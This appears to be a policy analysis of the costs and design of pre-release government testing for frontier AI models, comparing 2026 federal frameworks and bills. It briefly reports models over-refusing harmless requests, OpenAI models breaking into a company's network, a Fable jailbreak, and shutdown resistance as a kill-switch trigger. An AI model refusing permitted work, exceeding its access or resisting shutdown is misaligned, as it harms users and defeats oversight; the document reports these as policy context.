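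Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For this rule, ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded from all the rules tested that official figures may be too optimistic. But for this rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it. The highest estimate was also about four times the lowest, so these answers give little basis for correcting anyone's estimate.

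According to AEI, the same method gave higher figures for New York's RAISE Act. At the lawyers' wage, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the amended law.

Official estimates can also be unreliable. Rinehart describes how Congress's auditors reviewed 200 agency estimates of paperwork in 2018. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

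Small companies may also pay more for each hour of compliance work. California's study of new privacy rules assumed that a risk assessment takes 120 hours of in-house work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant. At a market rate of $148 an hour, the same work would cost $17,760.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closest to estimating the cost of pretesting. It priced the strictest version of the European rules then under discussion, which required internal tests, outside evaluation and documentation before a model went on sale. For each model, it assumed, among other costs, three months of San Francisco salaries for five extra employees.

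Its numbers fit the fixed-cost argument well. Compliance costs about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26, an increase of 1.7 times. Total investment rises 33 times, from €61 million to almost €2 billion. Compliance is therefore about 19 times as large a share of investment for the smaller model, though that share is still only 1.34%.

That percentage probably understates the burden on a small company. The calculation assumes that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on staff, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. If a developer spent €5 million on staff but the assumed amount on hardware and energy, its investment would be about €24 million and compliance would cost 3.4% of that. The estimate also leaves out red-teaming that leading companies already did but a newcomer would have to start paying for. The Future Society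 used its results to argue for stricter rules, just as AEI's larger figures support its case against them.

The 17% in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) is much higher than these figures, but it probably applies to much smaller projects. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a project that costs about €2.4 million, far less than a frontier model costs. The paper is about how companies might get around the EU's law, and it repeats other people's estimates without testing them.

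These figures support a narrow version of the objection. A testing duty could be very expensive for a project that costs a few million dollars, but it is hard to find a credible estimate that makes it expensive for a developer above the thresholds American officials have proposed.

### The objections of 2023 and 2024

Trade associations raised the issue on the day President Biden signed the 2023 order. NetChoice predicted in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* that the order would end up "stifling new companies and competitors". FedScoop noted that NetChoice represents Amazon, Google and Meta, and that two other critics of the order, the Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association, also represent some of the largest technology companies.

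These companies would benefit if new competitors stayed away, so they are an odd choice to speak for startups. They would also have to file the reports themselves, which gave them their own reason to object. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) noted that the same three companies belonged to other industry groups that had welcomed the order. The prediction may still be true, but it doesn't come from the companies supposedly at risk.

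Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in startups, criticized the order's use of a compute threshold, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Supporters of open-source AI complained that closed-model companies had too much influence in Washington. They were especially worried by the licensing system that Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI could afford a license more easily than most, had recommended to Congress. They thought it would shut out many developers.

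Chilson (2024) of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told a House committee that the order imposed a burden on software development generally and that Congress had never authorized it.

The most practical objection was that some models have no clear owner. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) pointed out that volunteers in several countries may build an open-source model together, with no company in charge. Under the proposed rule, the department would ask who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. Informal contributors might not know who had to answer, and some might leave the project to avoid the risk. The center, which promotes data-driven innovation, asked the department to adjust the questions for open models.

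That request was sensible, but the threshold already addressed most of the concern. Volunteers seldom have $100 million for a training run, and if someone donates computing power on that scale, officials can ask the donor. Modifying an existing model wouldn't have triggered a report either, unless the modification itself took more than 10^26 operations. The rule also didn't stop anyone from publishing weights. A company that published its weights could have answered the question about protecting them by saying that anyone can download them.

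Others were less worried about the order. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called it "good news on paper" for openness but warned that much depended on the details. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the AI policy think tank IAPS even wanted to widen the reporting rule so that employees and outside researchers could send information voluntarily.

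The order also told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, took part in the consultation and had joined Mozilla and academics in urging the Commerce Secretary to protect openness. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence about the added risks of open weights to justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence and to preserve the option of restricting some future models. The agency that would have collected developers' test results was also part of the Commerce Department.

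### Who got to read the 2026 rules

By August 2026 small developers had a different complaint, that they couldn't read the rules. Some smaller companies attended the White House briefing on August 4, but *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a person familiar with the briefing, who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Even those companies have to work partly from memory, because the White House didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios.

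A company that knows the rules in advance can hire the right staff, build the right kind of secure environment and leave room in its schedule. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes the review as a compliance cost that outsiders have to guess at.

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might keep some parts secret for security reasons, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and procedures. They argued that Congress needs this information to write a law.

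The letter's economic argument is that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its biggest firms, gains so much influence over regulators that the rules serve the firms instead of the public.

Part of what happened fits that description. A few large developers marked up a draft, officials finished the text, and most of those developers' competitors still can't read it. The large developers also help choose the trusted partners.

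The reported rules are harder to explain as regulatory capture. They apply to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, which the largest developers sell, and exempt open models, which compete with them on price. A company using the rules to hurt its rivals would be unlikely to exempt open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw the exemption as nearly the opposite of capture, telling Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

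A small company with a very capable closed model probably has the strongest complaint. It doesn't benefit from the exemption, and if nobody briefed the company, it can't find out whether its model qualifies or what the review would involve. The letter mentions smaller and open-source developers together, but the framework seems to treat them quite differently.

None of the signers is known for building AI models, so the letter is evidence of advocacy groups' fears rather than small developers' experience. Its main request would still be easy to grant, because officials can publish the procedures without publishing the tests. In early September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, also sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

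### What the exclusion of open models does for their developers

On the favorable reading, the exclusion spares open-weight developers the review, so they don't have to wait up to 30 days, send officials an unreleased model or pay for the work involved. Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the attention given to Chinese ones.

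Many companies had asked for a policy like that. In July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argued that the country needs a strong open ecosystem as well as leading individual models. The signers included a16z, Hugging Face, Y Combinator and the developers Arcee AI and Reflection. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from having more developers.

The exemption may have made little difference to open-weight developers so far. GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking tests, so if the NSA set its secret threshold near the level of the top models, an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 wouldn't have needed a review even without the exemption. The exemption will matter more as open-weight models improve, but it may not last that long. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering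 adding open-weight models.

Nolan reports that some people in the industry fear customers will come to prefer models that officials have reviewed, and that open-weight developers will lose business because they can't get the same review. Nolan also reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

For that to happen, customers would have to know which models officials had reviewed. The reported framework includes no certificate or public list, and the White House insists it doesn't approve releases. But developers can advertise a review themselves, as OpenAI did when it said GPT-5.6 had received a green light. A bank or hospital that has to justify its choice of software to regulators might find such a claim persuasive.

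There is no sales evidence of such a preference yet, and one hint suggests the opposite. In a letter of August 3, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after officials forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Other news could have moved the price, but investors may have concluded that government attention makes a model less reliable because officials can take it away, which nobody can do with a model that a customer has already downloaded.

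The favorable reading has more support for now because the saving is certain, while the preference is speculative. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would remove most of the remaining worry.

### Why review matters more for open weights

The exclusion makes less sense as a safety policy, because a developer can't fix or withdraw copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* adds that modifying a model takes less and less computing power, and that nobody monitors how people use a copy on their own machines.

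The only good argument for the exclusion is that open models trail closed ones by a few months. By the time an open model can do something dangerous, officials have probably seen a closed model do it, and defenders have had time to prepare. But closed models come with safeguards, and an open model may be the first to give criminals the same ability without them. Its release may therefore matter more than officials would expect from its score.

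Properly testing an open-weight model also takes more work. Testers have to assume that someone will retrain it, so they should retrain it themselves to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do. This raises costs for developers who often have less money.

Other costs would be lower for open-weight developers. A developer that plans to publish its weights would lose less if a copy leaked, so it could accept a cheaper secure environment than Anthropic or OpenAI would. It could also send the weights to CAISI for testing. If the government paid for the tests, an open-weight developer's main burden would be the wait. But CAISI's small budget limits how many models it could test.

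### What the exclusion means for Chinese models

Most of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review was never likely to reach them because their developers have little reason to give the NSA early access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

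Adding open models to the review would therefore mostly affect American ones:

| Developer | Longest wait with open models excluded | Longest wait with open models included |
|---|---|---|
| American, closed model | 30 days | 30 days |
| American, open model | None | 30 days |
| Chinese, open model | None | None, unless it volunteers |

The exclusion puts American closed models at a disadvantage against both American and Chinese open models, but removing it would make American open models lose ground to Chinese ones. Removing it might be worse for American policy, because a developer who wants downloadable weights can easily choose a Chinese model instead. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* claims that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools already use Chinese ones. The firm invests in American competitors, so the figure deserves some caution.

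Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". That is true compared with a rule that covered them, but a voluntary review can't bind them.

The government has other ways to deal with Chinese models after their release. According to Axios, officials have considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered trade restrictions on the developers and a public warning against using the models. The hosting conditions could be expensive for small American companies, which often choose Chinese models because they are cheap.

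### Companies that build on other companies' models

Many startups don't train large models. They pay to use one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build a product around it, such as a tool that checks contracts or finds bugs. They don't pay for prerelease testing, but they depend on the model provider's release schedule.

When a review delays a new model, these startups keep using the old one, so their products still work. They fall behind only if a competitor gets the new model first. For example, a startup selling bug-finding software would have had a weaker model than its competitor for 13 days if that competitor was one of the roughly 20 companies in the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

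The choice of early users therefore matters as much to a startup as the length of the wait. Developers used to make that choice themselves, and often included their largest business customers. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing a CNBC report, said that the administration had begun deciding which companies get the newest models. Neither system clearly favored startups. When Mythos 5 returned in June, for example, Anthropic said it went to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

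Losing a model already in use is much worse, as Anthropic's customers found when Fable 5 went offline in June. Startup Club's *Fable 5 Shutdown* argues that startups lack the lawyers and compliance teams that help large companies adapt. It is an opinion piece from a group for entrepreneurs and gives no figures. The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued because it had built its platform on Fable.

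Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online. But a startup that relies on one model has to rewrite its instructions and check the results before switching. The obvious protection is to keep a second model ready, but that is another fixed cost, which is harder for a small company to afford.

The shutdown came from export controls after release, so it isn't a cost of pretesting. A good review could prevent such shutdowns by finding a problem before anyone builds on the model. But government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, and that didn't protect its customers.

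The five senators worried about a less visible problem, that developers were "overcorrecting" in response to unclear government expectations. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. Anthropic's new filter for Fable also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. Large security firms can often get special access to a less restricted model, but a two-person firm may not know whom to ask.

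### Evidence of harm to small developers

No small American developer is publicly known to have canceled, delayed or moved a model because of federal pretesting. This is weak evidence that pretesting is harmless to small developers, because federal policy has hardly applied to them. The 2024 reporting rule never took effect, CAISI's announced agreements are with large developers, and the 2026 review leaves out open models.

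Some harm would also go unrecorded. An investor worried about future rules might decline to fund a startup, and no data would show the model the startup would have trained. The critics' strongest claims are about effects of this kind, which makes them equally hard to prove or refute.

The Next Web suggests watching whether officials brief open-source developers, since that would address much of the complaint about unequal information. Researchers could also compare the number of new American open-weight developers before and after a rule takes effect. Sooner than that, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many staff hours their reviews have taken, so that a smaller company could at least estimate what the same review would cost it.

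## Proposals to put pretesting into law

Several proposals from 2026 would settle by law questions that the unpublished August framework leaves open, such as which developers have to submit a model and how long officials may keep it. They differ on whether officials could stop a release, and two House bills wouldn't require a government test before release.

### Earlier bills in the Senate

In late 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The office would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

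In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting the Energy Department in charge of pretesting. Developers couldn't have deployed systems trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a federal evaluation program. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department could have proposed a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution. That would have made it hard to lower the threshold quickly as training became more efficient.

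### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the 2026 order, proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days later, would require outside evaluation and offers Congress several ways to block unsafe models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Two days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out.

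In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a long discussion draft in June called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which relies on independent verification organizations, private companies that the government licenses and developers hire. The same month, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which deals with shutting down models after something has gone wrong.

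Sexton, at the think tank Third Way, wants to require models to pass a review before release. The Federation of American Scientists, also a think tank, would keep the voluntary review but bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do technical work for the government under long-term contracts.

| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | How long | Who pays | Can the government block release? |
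|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable, threshold not set | CAISI | A deadline in law, length not set | The government | No |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 operations, from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | No fixed wait | Developers, possibly through a common fund, or the government | Yes, under some of the options |
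| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest companies | No wait, verifier reports at least every six months | The developer | Only by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from the system | Nobody before release | No wait | The developer, for the ability to shut down | No, but it can order a shutdown after an incident |
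| Sexton | Frontier models, by training volume and ability | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Not set, but any block must have a time limit | The government, or developers if they hire verifiers | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | Those above the NSA's threshold | Federally funded research centers | Up to 30 days, as now, plus some time for the extra step | The government, building on Defense Department contracts | No new power |

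### Whether officials could stop a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test a model and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this closer to advisory than mandatory. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be enough for most problems. But a developer could publish CAISI's warning and release the model anyway, and a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

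OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation, so a company that sells to the government would still have a commercial reason to wait for the result.

The FRONTIER Act includes a power to block models, but it does not require anyone to decide before a release whether to use it. A developer would publish a report on each new model, including the results of its own risk assessments, before or when releasing it. A licensed verifier would assess the company's safety practices as a whole, possibly only every six months. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so all three could have come out between two of the verifier's assessments.

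Some findings require the verifier to act sooner. If it learns that a new ability has invalidated its earlier findings, it has seven days to report this. If it finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

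Verifiers would judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass, though many people would want much better odds.

The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less. If one of those turned out to be dangerous, the Secretary couldn't use this power to stop it. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires that official to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower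 it.

One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency block releases without giving officials much discretion. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or too little time or access for a proper evaluation, or if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, and lawmakers could require the agency to get a court's approval first. These limits would make it hard to punish a company for political reasons, but the agency could not act if the evaluator missed something.

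Sexton's plan is the only one of the six that would require every frontier model to pass a review before release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block it would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Sexton doesn't set a deadline for the review, and developers would worry about that most.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model only after an incident, such as the model resisting shutdown or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. A model's behavior during red-teaming or other structured tests doesn't count. The discovery of the Fable jailbreak probably wouldn't have qualified either, since nobody had reported that kind of harm. The bill could work alongside pretesting but doesn't replace it.

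### What happens when testers run late

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even if the reason was a shortage of staff or computers. This fully answers the objection about delay, but the busier CAISI got, the fewer models it would test. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

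The number of testers matters more than the wording of the deadline. Suppose ten models arrive eight days apart, which is about the pace of American releases in autumn 2026. Each takes one team 30 days to test, and the deadline is also 30 days. If teams skip any model they can't finish in time, the results are:

| Testing teams | Models fully tested if the rest may go ahead | Wait for the tenth model if every model must be tested |
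|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 228 days |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 86 days |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 48 days |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 30 days |

Lawmakers would have to choose between seven untested models and a wait of more than seven months if the agency had one team, but not if it had four. A 15-day extension would raise the three-team figure from eight to nine and leave the others unchanged, so it would help an agency that is slightly short of staff but not one that is badly short.

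The real numbers would differ, because many releases are minor updates and some tests take less than 30 days. OpenAI wants clear rules on which updates need a new evaluation, which would reduce the testing load considerably. It also says the mandate should begin only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to carry it out. That is sensible, but without a starting date or guaranteed funding, the mandate might never begin.

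### Private assessors or government testers

Private verifiers could add capacity without waiting for Congress to fund a larger agency. They can also pay salaries closer to what AI companies pay. But a company that chooses and pays its own assessor may look for a lenient one, and assessors may be lenient to win repeat business.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing verifiers, requiring them to be independent of the industry, and revoking their licenses if models they approved turn out not to be safe enough. But it also limits their liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over a death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct with "clear and convincing evidence", so a verifier that was merely careless wouldn't have to pay damages.

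Anthropic's framework deals with the conflict of interest more directly, though it presents its suggestions only as possibilities. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, especially in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would then gain little from pleasing a company, because it couldn't choose them again.

Khan questions whether the country needs a private industry of assessors at all. The government uses private assessors in other fields, such as cloud security, because it has too many products to check itself. There are roughly five leading AI developers, so government staff might be able to start sooner than private assessors and would be easier to keep independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, similarly wants the government to provide the assessments first. It would then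 hand work over to approved private firms as a market develops, while keeping the authority to act if those firms fail.

Their approach seems better for the first few years. Government testers can also be too close to the industry, since many qualified testers will come from AI companies and may want to return. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan encourages such moves without proposing conflict-of-interest rules.

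### Civilian or security agencies

The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI, which is part of Commerce, do the testing. Civilian agencies can more easily publish their methods and work with outside researchers, but they know less about subjects such as offensive hacking. OpenAI wants security agencies to lend CAISI experts, data and classified computers. Khan warns that the clearances and arrangements for sharing such material don't yet exist in usable form, and that creating them could be harder than collecting the intelligence was.

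The Federation of American Scientists accepts the NSA's central role but objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The research centers in the Federation's proposal already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from AI companies because their outside work is limited.

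The centers aren't independent of the government, though, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. A center might hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark is badly designed or the threshold is too low. The plan therefore protects against pressure from developers much better than it protects developers from the NSA. It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would help companies that can't tell whether they are eligible.

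The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put testing under the Energy Department, a possible compromise because it is a civilian agency whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. But those laboratories know more about nuclear physics than about commercial software. It would be better for CAISI to run the process and publish the rules, while the NSA and the laboratories contribute classified tests in their own fields. Sexton's proposal would allow this because it combines classified and unclassified evaluation.

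### Costs for smaller and open-weight developers

The FRONTIER Act increases its demands with a company's size, measured over three years:

- A developer of any size with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
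- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed verifier.

FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that under the bill, an auditor checks only whether a large developer follows its own framework, while a verifier judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors argue that these size thresholds let smaller companies avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

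They are mostly right. If an annual audit cost $2 million, three audits would cost $6 million, or 0.6% of the $1 billion that the smallest "large" developer spends on AI. That would be about 12% of its revenue if it earned just over $50 million, but a company with $1 billion to spend on AI can probably afford it.

In its blueprint, OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups but doesn't specify the threshold for testing. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Government-run tests would cost the startup less, because it would provide access and staff time but wouldn't have to pay an assessor.

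The AI Kill Switch Act measures a model's size by the cost of its computing instead of the number of operations. As computing gets cheaper, developers can do larger training runs without reaching the $100 million threshold. This protects new companies better than a fixed number of operations does, but it also exempts more of the capable models. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider the burden on small businesses.

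None of the proposals solves the problem of open weights. A developer would have to obey a FRONTIER Act emergency order, which also applies to modified versions of its model, but the order couldn't recall copies that other people had already downloaded. The kill switch bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it doesn't apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Neither House bill requires the government to test an open-weight model before release, when the results could still make a difference.

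OpenAI's proposed limit on which models agencies may use would at least apply to foreign open-weight models. A Chinese developer that never dealt with CAISI could still publish its model, but federal agencies couldn't use it, and contractors couldn't build it into products for sensitive government work. An American startup that relied on a cheap Chinese model would have to switch models or give up those customers.

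### The case against any mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to release new technology unless someone can show that it will do serious harm. On this view, testing every advanced model in advance delays many harmless products to catch a few dangerous ones, and the government should instead prosecute hackers, let victims sue careless companies, and write new rules only for problems that existing law can't handle.

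A mandate also raises practical objections. Sexton, who supports one, concedes that agencies can be very slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. AI companies release new models every few months. Officials also get more blame for approving something dangerous than for holding back something useful, so those with the power to block releases tend to be cautious. A later administration can also use that power for other purposes.

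OpenAI wants the evaluations and reports to cover loss of control and how close AI is to improving itself without human help, but Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure either. If a law requires an evaluation that nobody knows how to do well, developers pay for it and the public may trust the result more than it should.

These objections are strongest against a license with no deadline and much weaker against OpenAI's plan, which sets a legal limit on how long a model can be held up. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for the disasters these proposals are meant to address, since a company that caused $1 trillion of damage couldn't pay for it. The objections also depend on developers being free to release what they like if there is no mandate, which they weren't in June 2026.

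### Whether a law would burden developers less than discretion

Sexton argues that the government can already veto releases through executive orders and export controls, and that a law would make this power predictable. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the Act. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means.

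If the Act had been in force when officials learned of the Fable jailbreak in June, the Commerce Secretary could still have suspended the model just as quickly. But the order would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and explain any corrective action that would help. Anthropic said the letter it received contained no details of the security concern.

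The company could then have requested a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would have had 30 days to decide and would have borne the burden of proof. A provisional order like this expires after at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have had to make a full written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

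The protection is limited because courts couldn't review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Officials could therefore shut down a model for 45 days and let the order expire without a judge deciding whether it was justified. The Fable shutdown, by comparison, lasted 18 days. The kill switch bill is better for developers in this respect because it lets them go to a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order.

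Anthropic's main defense, that other AI models could do the same thing, might also have failed under the FRONTIER Act. The Act excludes dangerous information that is already public only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model.

Officials could also try to avoid the Act by giving a different reason for an order. The June letter mentioned foreign military intelligence users. A future Secretary could say that an order was meant to keep technology from China's military and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a court would have to decide whether to believe the Secretary. The request to limit GPT-5.6 raises the same problem, because the Act covers informal pressure only if the reason was an imminent catastrophic risk.

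Even so, a developer would be better off under the FRONTIER Act than with the treatment Anthropic and OpenAI received, because it can budget for audits but not for losing a leading product overnight. The advantage is less clear for a company that officials have left alone, since it would take on new duties in exchange for protection it may never need.

### State laws as part of the bargain

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and many developers want Congress to replace them with a single national rule, a step known as preemption. Supporters of testing can use preemption in negotiations, because companies may accept federal duties in return for it.

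Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group found the June draft too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors responded by narrowing the preemption. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July bill preempts state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

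The FRONTIER Act still has a version of the timing problem Khan warned about in OpenAI's plan, which was that Congress could cancel state rules years before the federal system worked. The bill's section on state laws has no delayed starting date, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. Even if officials took the full 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and then licensed one immediately, the largest developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so some of their requirements could end before federal ones replace them.

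Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect. Anthropic opposes any preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't meet that condition, because it doesn't require an outside evaluation of each model and doesn't let officials block a release unless the risk is imminent.

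### Where Congress stands in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with sponsors from both parties. The bill also went to the Science Committee, where a draft (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law. The FRONTIER Act gives its duties to a new under secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes it for doing little to set up that official's office. The bill also contains no money for CAISI, although the June draft called for at least $100 million a year.

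Senators were also negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block unsafe models, let companies challenge a block in federal court, and override state laws. The senators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

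The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will die. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but Democrats will control both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will no longer decide which bills reach a vote. Democratic leaders will probably be more open to government testing and less willing to override state laws.

The bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. In May, Trump canceled the signing of even a voluntary review, partly out of concern about slowing American companies. But the administration also wants to limit state AI laws, so a bill that combined mandatory testing with narrow preemption would give both the administration and supporters of testing something they want.
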